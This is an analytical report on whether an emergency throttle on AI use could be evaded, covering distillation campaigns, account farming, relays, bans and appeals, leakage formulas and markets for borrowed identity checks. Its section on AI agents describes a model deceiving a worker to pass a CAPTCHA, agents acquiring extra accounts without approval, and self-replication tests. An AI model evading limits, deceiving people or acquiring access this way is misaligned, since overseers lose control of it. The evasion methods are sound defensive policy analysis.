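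An enthusiastic new customer can look like someone sharing an account. AppleInsider.ru's *За что на самом деле блокируют в Claude* describes a list, compiled by users of a Chinese forum, of habits they believe count against a Claude account. The list includes buying the expensive Max plan straight after signing up and using a week's quota in a few hours. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of it. Someone who shares one subscription among ten customers would do both of these things, but so might a programmer who had just discovered the product.

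A throttle would make these behavioural signals less useful. Once quotas fell, many honest customers would reach them every day, and some would open second accounts or return to old ones. Relays would have to spread the same work over more accounts, so each account would look more ordinary. Shared cards and addresses would probably remain more informative, because lower quotas wouldn't cause unrelated customers to pay with the same card.

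Providers also change which signals they use. Okta reports that Anthropic plans to remove its time-zone check for Chinese users because it has developed other detection methods. The check was weak evidence on its own, since Singapore and Taiwan keep the same time as China.

### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure shows how a provider combines such signals. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, which means training other models on its answers. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

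| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Main basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image recognition, and use of tools and computers | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
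| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Metadata is the information sent with a request, other than its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

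The DeepSeek accounts are the clearest example of clustering. They shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was balancing load across them. Moonshot's operation was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes.

Another clue was the repetition of prompts that are unremarkable on their own. Anthropic saw hundreds of coordinated accounts together send tens of thousands of variations on a request for a careful data analysis with all the reasoning written out.

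Across the three campaigns, each account averaged about 690 exchanges. Over two months, that would be fewer than 12 a day, compared with about 26 in Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba. Usage varied widely, though, and Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

The laboratories bought access through relays, including the network of more than 20,000 accounts that also carried other customers' requests. Anthropic therefore had to separate the laboratories' exchanges from the rest, and the accuracy of its totals depends on how well it did this. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports a later allegation that MiniMax itself ran a relay through a shell company. If MiniMax was already running the relay in February, some of the 13 million exchanges may have come from ordinary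 customers.

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An operator that can do this could presumably move to an unthrottled model just as quickly. The episode also shows that finding a campaign doesn't immediately end it. Anthropic may have kept watching to learn more, or it may not have banned accounts fast enough.

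These findings are Anthropic's own, and its disclosure describes the evidence without including the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the totals or the attributions. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the result. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026, for CNN) notes that the company presented the campaigns as an argument for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

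OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models, and Google has reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning, according to The Hacker News. These reports make it more plausible that distillation campaigns exist, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figures.

CNN asked all three laboratories for comment, and its report included no reply. They didn't answer a later request from CNBC either, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, an account of CNBC's report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. When the US government made similar accusations in September, China's commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times.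 Some independent researchers were also sceptical when American officials claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, and pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

### What banning achieves

The 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 amount to about 63,000 a day. Anthropic doesn't publish the reasons for them, according to *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, so the share that concerned evasion is unknown. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure would be only 0.2% of the total, even if Anthropic had banned all of them in those six months. Automated registration seems the most likely source of millions of banned accounts, but the published figures don't confirm this.

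The campaigns continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report published in September, describes further attacks by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot, up from the 3.4 million that Anthropic disclosed for Moonshot in February. Better detection may explain some of that increase, and the February figure may cover a different length of time, but the earlier bans didn't stop these companies.

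The September report also includes the best evidence on how quickly an operator can recover from a ban. Alibaba used Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. This fits Qian's claim that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours, but doesn't prove it, because the second pool already existed and switching to it was much easier than opening 5,000 new accounts.

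If an account survives for time L and the operator needs time R to replace it, its place in the pool is filled L/(L + R) of the time. With a six-hour replacement time, the pool stays at 98% of its full size if accounts last 15 days, but at only 25% if they last two hours. If the operator keeps enough accounts in reserve, R is close to zero and the pool stays full until the reserve runs out.

Bans can come quickly. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, sometimes in less than two hours. One user quoted by 新智元 lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending a message. But many people in Hong Kong reportedly used Claude through VPNs for months before losing their accounts, so how quickly a ban comes seems to depend on how distinctive the behavior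 is.

The speed of bans also determines whether a relay can profit from accounts it pays for. The LessWrong user estimates that a fully used $200 subscription pays for itself after 15 days if the relay resells the usage at 10% of list price, or after five days at 30%. A ban within hours would make the relay lose money, unless it paid with stolen cards.

A throttle could help a relay break even sooner. If the throttle halved the allowance but scarcity raised the resale price to list price, the relay could sell $2,000 worth of use a month and recover its $200 in three days. Providers would then have to ban accounts faster than before to keep resale unprofitable.

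Anthropic has reported much better results from blocking individual requests. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that new methods appear to have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. CNN Chile reports a similar drop in the extraction of Claude's reasoning after the company introduced a classifier, a program that recognises such attempts. Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier text in a conversation and set stricter limits for customers who kept trying. Since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests in areas where its classifier makes very few mistakes.

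This result probably wouldn't carry over to a throttle. The classifier looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, whereas someone using a second account to finish a programming job sends ordinary requests. A distiller who gets no useful data also has little reason to continue, but most evaders want ordinary answers. Anthropic expects distillers and its defences to keep adapting to each other, and says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

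The US agencies suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers or a weaker model without telling them. Because their accounts would stay open, distillers would have less reason to replace them. But the agencies found that distillers test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. In a throttle, this approach would still use computing power on people the provider meant to refuse. It would also harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected, because they can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

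### Wrongful bans

In the first half of 2026, 42,000 appeals to Anthropic succeeded, about 10.6% of the total. In the second half of 2024, 1,500 of 36,000 succeeded, or about 4% (Anthropic, 2025). In both periods, users filed between three and four appeals for every hundred bans. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, or that it had become better at correcting them.

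The reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans, but that isn't the error rate, since many banned users never appeal and some who appeal successfully may have misled the reviewer.

The best-documented mistake affected a whole office at Belo, a Latin American financial technology company, where Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts on 18 April 2026. The notice, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, said that automated systems had found many signals of a violation and that Anthropic's staff had then reviewed them, but it didn't name the violation. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X in a post that went viral. More than 15 hours later he announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts, apparently after a false positive (Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*).

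The signals that led to the Belo ban are unknown, so links between its accounts may not have been the cause. But the case shows why wrongly banning a whole company can do more harm than wrongly banning one person: everyone loses access at once, so no colleague can help. Human review didn't prevent this error, though it may have prevented others.

Other complaints are harder to judge. In *Меня заблокировали в Claude* (2026), a writer for AppleInsider.ru says he lost his account on 1 October even though he always connected from the same Finnish IP address and paid with his own Uzbek card. Anthropic serves both countries. He suspects that the address looked like a data centre's rather than a household's. But a Russian using a private VPN server in Finland would look the same, so the ban may have been correct under the regional policy.

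Anthropic promised him a decision on his appeal within ten days and rejected the appeal in less than three. If a throttle lasted a week and an appeal took ten days, a wrongly banned hospital or business could lose access for the whole emergency. Appeals would probably also take longer during a throttle, because more people would open extra accounts and more of those people would be banned.

Providers have milder options than a ban, such as asking the holder of a flagged account for an identity document or blocking only the suspicious requests. Anthropic says its distillation filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a programmer whose software sends 1,000 requests a day would lose at most about one a day on average, while a mistaken ban would stop all 1,000.

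During a throttle, a provider could also put each suspected pool of accounts under one shared quota. If it made a mistake, the customers would keep their conversation histories and some access while they explained themselves. A quota meant for one person would still be nearly useless to an office of 60, so the provider would need a quick way to raise it for genuine companies.

### Sharing indicators between companies

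A provider sees only the part of an account pool that uses its own service. The US agencies found that Chinese laboratories spread their traffic over several model providers, clouds and aggregators, and use software that automatically tries another route when one company blocks them. The agencies recommend that these companies compare what they see. A payment card or network address that appears on two accounts at each of five companies would look much more suspicious if those companies knew about all ten accounts.

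Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. These are details, such as network addresses and domain names, that another company can look for in its own records. Anthropic also gets some leads from outside intelligence partners, according to its *Threat Intelligence*.

Shared indicators, such as proxies, can expose several customers of one supplier. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, it traced the operator of an account to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account belonged to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

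However, indicators soon go out of date. Disposable email addresses and virtual cards may be useless as evidence by the time another company receives them. Sharing helps most when operators reuse something expensive to replace, such as a server or a company registration.

A company that receives a warning may not act on it. Okta reported two web addresses belonging to one reseller to Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for other companies. Cloudflare placed a phishing warning in front of one site but, as of 16 July 2026, had declined to act on the other.

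If only one provider improves its defences, some of the use moves elsewhere. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic claims that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. Anthropic could count this as a success for Fable 5, but total AI use may hardly have changed.

Sharing could also spread mistakes. During the suspension, Molina said Belo had access to Google's Gemini and would move its programming to OpenAI's Codex if Anthropic didn't resolve the problem soon. If Anthropic had passed Belo's details to other companies before discovering its error, Belo might have lost those alternatives too.

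## How much an emergency throttle would leak

The best evidence on how much AI use breaks a provider's rules comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimates in the filing that customers who violated its rules provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate covers what they paid before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts.

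EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 2 November gives total revenue for the period as $33.242 billion. The rule-breakers therefore paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion, according to a calculation in Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). That is about $6–9 million a day.

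### What the revenue figure counts

The estimate covers all customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms, not just those who evaded a limit. Someone who writes scam emails from a single account would presumably count, although a throttle would reduce their use like anyone else's. EconoTimes notes that the filing doesn't identify the customers, and other outlets describe them differently. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* lists unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says the total probably includes rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. There seems to be no public breakdown.

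The estimate also leaves out everyone Anthropic hasn't caught. The company expanded its monitoring only in August and September, and told investors that the figure may change as it finds violations it had missed. Stolen API keys are especially hard to catch, because the victim pays the bill and looks like any other customer. And when a relay uses up Anthropic's free credits, there is no revenue to count.

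Channel NewsAsia's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of similar size. An Anthropic executive expected the 2025 ownership rule to affect "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which would be a few per cent of that year's revenue. But his figure covered companies that the rule was about to exclude, many of which had bought access openly.

The nine months ended before the bans of October and November, so rule-breakers may account for less revenue now. In Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026), Ivan Kopylov, technical lead of the Russian company MWS AI, says that about nine in ten active Russian accounts have faced some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block. The article doesn't explain how he counted. Even if he is right, Russia probably makes little difference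 to the worldwide total. The same article puts Russian spending on foreign AI models through Chinese proxies at 100–150 million roubles a month. That is $1.3–1.9 million at 80 roubles to the dollar, compared with the roughly $180–260 million a month that the rule-breakers in the filing paid Anthropic.

### From revenue to use

A throttle cuts use, and 6% of revenue could be a much larger or smaller share of use because some customers pay far less per token than others. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

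Flat-price subscriptions are the main problem within Anthropic's own revenue. In 2025 the company earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use and $789 million, or about 17% of revenue, from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If a $200 subscription can provide $4,000 worth of tokens, as the relay user on LessWrong estimated, a relay that uses its subscriptions fully gets 20 times as many tokens per dollar as a customer who pays list price.

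Suppose Anthropic earns $100, of which $17 comes from subscriptions and $6 from rule-breakers. We measure use at list price, and assume that rule-breakers use their subscriptions fully while other subscribers use $5 worth of tokens for each dollar they pay. The $5 is a guess, and the split between subscriptions and other revenue may have changed since 2025.

| How the rule-breakers pay | Their use | Everyone's use | Their share of use |
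|---|---|---|---|
| All by the token | $6 | $168 | 4% |
| Half by the token, half through subscriptions | $63 | $213 | 30% |
| All through subscriptions | $120 | $258 | 47% |

The first row is probably too low, because relays have good reason to prefer subscriptions. The last row is probably too high, because foreign subsidiaries and shell companies often buy API access and pay by the token. All three figures should be reduced to exclude use by people who broke no quota, such as the scammer with one account, and increased to include undetected evasion.

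The estimates below use 6% as a low case and 30% as a high case. Both are illustrative, and the true figure could lie outside this range.

### A formula for a per-account cap

Suppose that a throttle lets each account keep a fraction c of its normal use. A share s of demand comes from users who can spread their work over k accounts for every one they needed before. Everyone else stays with the account they have. As a fraction of normal, total use is then

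(1 − s)c + s × min(1, kc).

The first term is the use of people who comply. The second is the use of evaders, who get k times the reduced allowance but stop at their normal use, which is why the formula takes the smaller of 1 and kc. Without evasion, total use would be c. Leakage, the share of the intended cut that evasion restores, is

s × (min(1, kc) − c) / (1 − c).

With an 80% cut (c = 0.2), the formula gives the following results.

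| Accounts for every one needed before (k) | Total use if s = 6% | Leakage | Total use if s = 30% | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 1.5% | 26% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 3% | 32% | 15% |
| 5 or more | 24.8% | 6% | 44% | 30% |

Leakage can't exceed s, because evaders can at most restore their own normal use. They fully restore it when k is at least 1/c. If the throttle halves each account's use, two accounts are enough, so a mild throttle is easier to defeat completely than a severe one.

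After an 80% cut, evaders would need five times as many accounts to return to their normal usage. If a provider has a million accounts of equal size, evaders with 6% of demand would have to add 240,000 accounts to their usual 60,000, and evaders with 30% of demand would have to add 1.2 million to their usual 300,000. The largest single network that Anthropic described in February had just over 20,000 accounts. Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day, so people can evidently register accounts in these quantities, but evaders would also have to keep them open long enough to use them.

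Some individuals could afford five times as many accounts. Xiaopai Liu would need 35 Max subscriptions instead of seven, which would cost him an extra $2,800 a month. His difficulty would be getting and keeping the accounts.

### Accounts with room to spare

The formula treats c as a fraction of what each account normally uses. Providers would find it easier to cut quotas, but a lower quota doesn't affect an account whose usage stays below it. An operator whose accounts each use a fifth of their quota can continue as before after an 80% quota cut, as if it had started with k = 5.

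The distillers that Anthropic exposed in February seem to have been in this position. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total, so unless the exchanges were very long, a cap would have slowed them only if it was too low for ordinary subscribers to work under. By contrast, a relay that keeps its accounts busy loses almost the full 80% at once.

Basing the cap on recent use would affect both kinds of operator equally. A distillation account that had been making 12 requests a day could make two or three. But the provider would have to choose the reference period carefully, because operators who expected a throttle could send pointless requests through idle accounts to raise their allowance. They would then use more computing power just before the emergency.

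The customers who provide a large part of Anthropic's revenue probably couldn't use account farming at all. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. They paid an average of about $185 million a month each. The highest standard API tier allows spending of $200,000 a month, so one of these companies would need more than 900 such accounts to replace its normal use. Anthropic would very likely notice, and the company would risk a contract it depends on.

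If use roughly follows revenue among these customers, cutting five accounts to a fifth of their current use would remove about 20% of all Claude use. The provider would need five conversations and no identity checks. This suggests that a provider in a hurry should begin with its largest customers. Financial Express reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months, still few enough to contact individually.

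An equal quota for every account would give a company that serves millions of people through one API account the same allowance as a student. The company would have to shut down its service, and its users would look for the same help elsewhere. A cap in proportion to recent use avoids this, but leaves large customers with large allowances that they could resell. A company that normally pays $185 million a month would still have $37 million worth of use after an 80% cut, and in a shortage some of its staff or customers might offer a high price for part of it.

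### Capping the total instead

Under an aggregate cap, extra accounts change who gets the remaining capacity, but total use stays at the level the provider intended. A farm with 20,000 of a million equally treated accounts gets 2% of that capacity. If it opens another 80,000, its share rises to about 9%, and each account outside the farm loses about 7% of its allowance.

This makes the choice of how to share out the remaining capacity less urgent, but still important. If the provider divides it equally among accounts, every customer has a reason to open more. If it serves whoever asks first, relays benefit because their software retries refused requests automatically. If it divides capacity in proportion to recent use, new accounts get nothing. The provider could also raise prices until demand falls to the capped level, which would remove the benefit of opening more accounts. But a price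 rise favours rich customers, including companies with much less urgent needs than a public hospital.

An aggregate cap also stops growth from raising total use. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and use grew faster, because new prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. If growth on this scale came from new customers, each with a fifth of a normal allowance, a per-account cap that began at 20% of normal use would let through 29% three months later, even if no one evaded it. This hardly matters for a throttle that lasts a few days, but for one that lasts months it could matter more than account farming does in the low case.

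The total has to include use everywhere the model runs. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Reuters. If use was split the same way, and the company cut only its own apps and API to a fifth, total Claude use would fall to about 58% of normal instead of 20%. That is a loss of nearly half the intended cut, even if no customers moved. Customers who switched from Anthropic to one of the clouds would weaken the effect further. An order would therefore have to apply to the model across all its sellers, and the cloud companies would have to report their use quickly enough for someone to add it up.

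An aggregate cap is also more practical to enforce, because the provider can take servers out of service without knowing who its customers are. Mistakes in detecting linked accounts would make the split of remaining capacity less fair, but they couldn't undo the cut in total usage.

Counting servers is also better than counting answers, because relays that keep moving conversations between accounts use more computing power per answer, and a cap on answers wouldn't limit that extra use.

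### Use that moves to other providers

Even a perfect aggregate cap at one company doesn't stop its customers from going to another. Suppose the providers who serve 70% of demand cut usage to a fifth of its normal level, and the rest don't. Out of every 100 units of normal use, the cut removes 56. If the other providers have room for 15 more units and customers fill it, that replaces 27% of what was cut and brings total use to 59 units.

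Account farming at the throttled providers would add to this. The table below combines the two and assumes evaders can obtain five times as many accounts. Demand for the spare capacity exceeds 15 units in every row, so other providers fill up.

| Kind of cap | Evaders' share of demand | Units restored by extra accounts | Units restored elsewhere | Total use | Share of the cut undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
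| Aggregate | Any | 0 | 15 | 59 | 27% |
| Per-account | 6% | 3.4 | 15 | 62.4 | 33% |
| Per-account | 30% | 16.8 | 15 | 75.8 | 57% |

In the low case, other providers undo more than four times as much of the cut as account farming does, and in the high case the two undo about the same amount. So unless spare capacity is much smaller than 15 units, adding the other providers to the throttle would help at least about as much as stopping every account farm.

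The 15 units are an assumption, and nobody seems to publish how much inference capacity is idle. Anthropic's filing gives some reason to think that a provider can't expand quickly. According to EconoTimes, the company arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and buys short-term capacity, which is more expensive, when demand exceeds what it has. Its rivals would probably do the same in an emergency, so their expansion would depend on how much short-term capacity they could find.

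The throttle itself might free up the computing capacity that competitors would need, because a provider that cut its use to a fifth would leave many chips idle. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must keep paying for the computing capacity it has committed to rent, whatever happens to its business. It would therefore lose money on idle chips and might want to sublet them. If competitors rented all of that capacity, they could in principle restore most of the 56 units. A throttle on total inference would therefore have to keep those chips from running other companies' models, but a throttle meant only to restrict one dangerous model would not.

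Customers also have to be willing to switch, and some evidently are. Open-weight models' share of Vercel's text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in four months, without an emergency. Some of the increase may come from new applications rather than customers leaving closed models, and a few heavy users could account for much of it. Whether a similar shift could happen in a few days depends more on hardware than on customers.

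### The first days of a shortage

An emergency might change who evades the limits. After an 80% cut, a relay that depends on subscriptions would have to charge about 25% of list price to break even, which is near the top of what relays charge now. Many bargain hunters would leave, which would lower s. But customers with urgent work who had never broken a rule would start looking for extra accounts, which would raise s. These customers can pay much more than the bargain hunters, so the share of demand behind evasion would probably grow, though perhaps not on the first day.

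Evaders would need time to open enough accounts to offset the throttle. Suppose that for every 100 accounts they normally use, they hold 25 in reserve and can open 10 more a day, net of bans. Then k is 1.25 when the throttle begins and 4.25 after 30 days. For an 80% cut, the formula gives the following leakage.

| Time since the throttle began | k | Leakage if s = 6% | Leakage if s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
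| First hours | 1.25 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 7 days | 1.95 | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| 30 days | 4.25 | 4.9% | 24.4% |

On these assumptions, a per-account cap works well for about a week, even if evaders make up nearly a third of demand, and then weakens steadily. This result depends heavily on how many spare accounts evaders hold. With 200 spare accounts for every 100 in use, k would be 3 at the start, and leakage in the high case would reach 15% within hours. The size of these reserves is therefore one of the most useful things for a provider to find out in advance. It could start by counting accounts that have never been used much but share a card or network address with heavily used ones.

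A sign-up freeze would stop the growth in this table. A provider can close its registration page within hours. Leakage would then stay near its first-day level, or fall as the provider banned accounts that the operators couldn't replace. The freeze would have to begin before the throttle was publicly announced, because account farmers and worried customers would otherwise rush to register.

The freeze would also turn away genuine new customers, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic has many of them. That seems fairly minor for a few days compared with an 80% cut for everyone else, but over several months it would be serious and would send newcomers to competitors. A provider could reduce the harm by giving new accounts a very small quota, which would let people try the product but make farming accounts slow and expensive.

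A freeze doesn't stop owners of existing accounts from selling them, lending them or using them again after a long gap. Basing each allowance on recent use would limit most dormant accounts, and the provider could refuse increases until the throttle ended. Together, these rules would be harsh on customers whose needs had suddenly grown, so someone would have to review requests for exceptions. Evaders would apply too, and reviewers who had to decide within hours would approve some false claims.

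A few exemptions can increase total use more than a lot of farming. If the provider exempts customers who account for 10% of normal demand from an 80% cut, total use rises from 20% to 28% of normal. In the low case, successful farming raises it only to 24.8%.

### When the evader is an AI agent

People may increasingly use extra accounts through AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. A customer could ask an agent to keep working until a program is finished, and the agent might look for another account when it reached a limit. Opening and managing five accounts is tedious for a person, which probably holds down both s and k today, but an agent that did the work would remove that obstacle.

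An agent could also act without its user's approval. In its filing, quoted by Mint, Anthropic warned investors that its models have already taken harmful actions that no user or third party directed. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists loss of control among the incidents that would justify an emergency order, so a government might impose a throttle because of such an agent.

Published tests of whether models can get past sign-up checks are suggestive but old. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described a test in which the model, claiming to have poor eyesight, persuaded a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, so the test measured persuasion more than independence. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to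 copy itself and keep running. Models at the time could set up servers at cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither result is a reliable guide to what an agent could do in late 2026.

An agent may not need to pass an identity check itself. Account sellers already pay people to do this, and a finished Claude Pro account costs about $50. An agent with some money and a way to spend it could buy one, or use a relay that doesn't require identification. Its access would then depend more on having money than on being able to imitate a face. It could also use stolen keys, which it wouldn't need to buy if someone had published them by mistake.

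Unlike a human evader, an agent that runs on a provider's model sends that provider every step of its plan, including the attempt to open another account. The provider could block those requests or train the model to refuse them, but an agent that could switch to another model with weaker safeguards would escape both measures.

Average leakage does not show whether a throttle would slow an uncontrolled agent. A throttle with 6% leakage would reduce total use almost as much as intended, but an agent that had gathered enough accounts would keep running at full speed, while the people trying to stop it would have only a fifth of their normal AI use. To slow the agent, the provider would have to find and close its accounts or stop the model altogether.

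## Identity checks on account holders and how they are evaded

Account farming would stop working if a provider could give each person one quota, however many accounts they opened. The usual identity check, which matches a government document to a live selfie, does not guarantee this, because it mainly confirms that somebody holds the document, and an account farmer can hire somebody who does.

### What Anthropic asks for

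Anthropic announced its identity check in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot to have one. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a customer may see the prompt when using certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. In June a spokesman described a narrower check, which applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)).

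From October, many more people reported being asked to verify their identity. The Insider reports that these requests follow suspicious activity and sometimes come as spot checks. According to EconoTimes, using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it can also prompt a request. Anthropic hasn't published how many people it has asked.

According to Vesti.ru, the user selects the country that issued their document, photographs it, and takes a selfie while turning their head. They can't use Claude until they finish. Anthropic accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not photocopies, expired documents, temporary paper IDs or digital IDs. In April, users could take the selfie with a webcam, but by the end of August Anthropic's instructions mentioned only a phone. By then Anthropic had also added a check for organisations, in which a representative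 supplies a business registration number and their own ID.

An outside company, Persona, examines the document and tests whether the selfie shows a live person, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. Persona keeps the images. Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal, and says it doesn't train models on them. The privacy policy that took effect in July also covers a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can compare with another face.

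According to Help Net Security, neither ChatGPT nor Gemini required a similar check in April. But OpenAI had been checking some API customers since April 2025. To use certain models, an organisation needed a representative with a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

### Four facts about an account holder

A provider might want to know that a person exists, has no other account, is the one using this account, and is eligible for the service. Anthropic's check is good evidence that the person exists. Sellers can fake a document and a face, but they have little reason to when a real person will complete the check for less than $2.

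A throttle depends much more on whether the person has another account. Xiaopai Liu, the entrepreneur who needs six or seven Claude subscriptions, is a real person each time he signs up. Anthropic's instructions give no limit on how many accounts one document can verify. The company could compare documents or faces across accounts, but it hasn't said whether it does. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian company, told Kommersant in October that one of his employees had lost an account in the bans and registered a new one. This is only one anecdote, and the second account may not have lasted.

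The selfie connects a person to an account only when it is taken, so a new owner can then use the account for months. A passport is also weak evidence of eligibility, which depends on location and control rather than citizenship.

### The market in borrowed identities

Sellers get past the check by paying people in countries that Anthropic serves to open accounts. Cheng interviewed two Indonesians who had found offers of this work on X. One, aged 24, opened an account and bought a subscription at the brokers' expense. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about 90 cents), which she estimated was 3% of her monthly income. The other, a university student, invited about 20 people to do the work. She said each completed job paid 30,000 rupiah (about $1.60) to the person who did it and 20,000 to her. Some had to take a face check, and the job ended if they failed it.

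Cheng reports that on 8 November 2026 the Indonesian publication Siberaman counted 28 offers from 16 online sellers to help with Claude's identity check. A Chinese-language price tracker listed 17 of the offers as in stock, with prices starting at 65 yuan. One seller advertised documents from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia, and warned that Claude might ban an account immediately after it passed, with no refund. An online shop charged $20 for a check. If it paid its recruits the amounts the student described, including her commission, it would keep about $17 before other costs.

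A similar market appeared in Russia after the October checks. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, found intermediaries who charged 1,000–13,000 roubles to verify a customer's existing account with a foreigner's documents. Already verified accounts cost 8,000–20,000 roubles on average. Packages that also included a subscription and a month of support started at 42,000 roubles, or about $525.

Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* says the intermediaries recruit workers from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan at building sites, and charge customers 4,000–5,000 roubles. Its source is a Telegram channel. CNews lists more countries and also mentions recruitment at building sites, so the two reports may share a source.

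The table compares these prices with a $200 monthly subscription, at about 18,400 rupiah, 6.7 yuan or 80 roubles to the dollar.

| What the money buys | Local price | In dollars | Share of one month's subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indonesian recruit's work | 16,000–30,000 rupiah | $0.90–1.60 | Under 1% |
| A check from the cheapest listed seller | 65 yuan | $10 | 5% |
| A check from the online shop | $20 | $20 | 10% |
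| A check on an existing account, Russia | 1,000–13,000 roubles | $12.50–160 | 6–80% |
| An account that has already passed, Russia | 8,000–20,000 roubles | $100–250 | 50–125% |

The buyer pays for the check only once, so over six months a $20 check adds less than 2% to the cost of a $200-a-month plan. The higher Russian prices may partly reflect the time sellers spend on individual customers. A broker told Cheng that he charges individuals more for this reason and negotiates a bulk rate with relays and operators of account pools, who bring him accounts in batches. The customers who matter most for leakage therefore probably pay near the bottom of the range.

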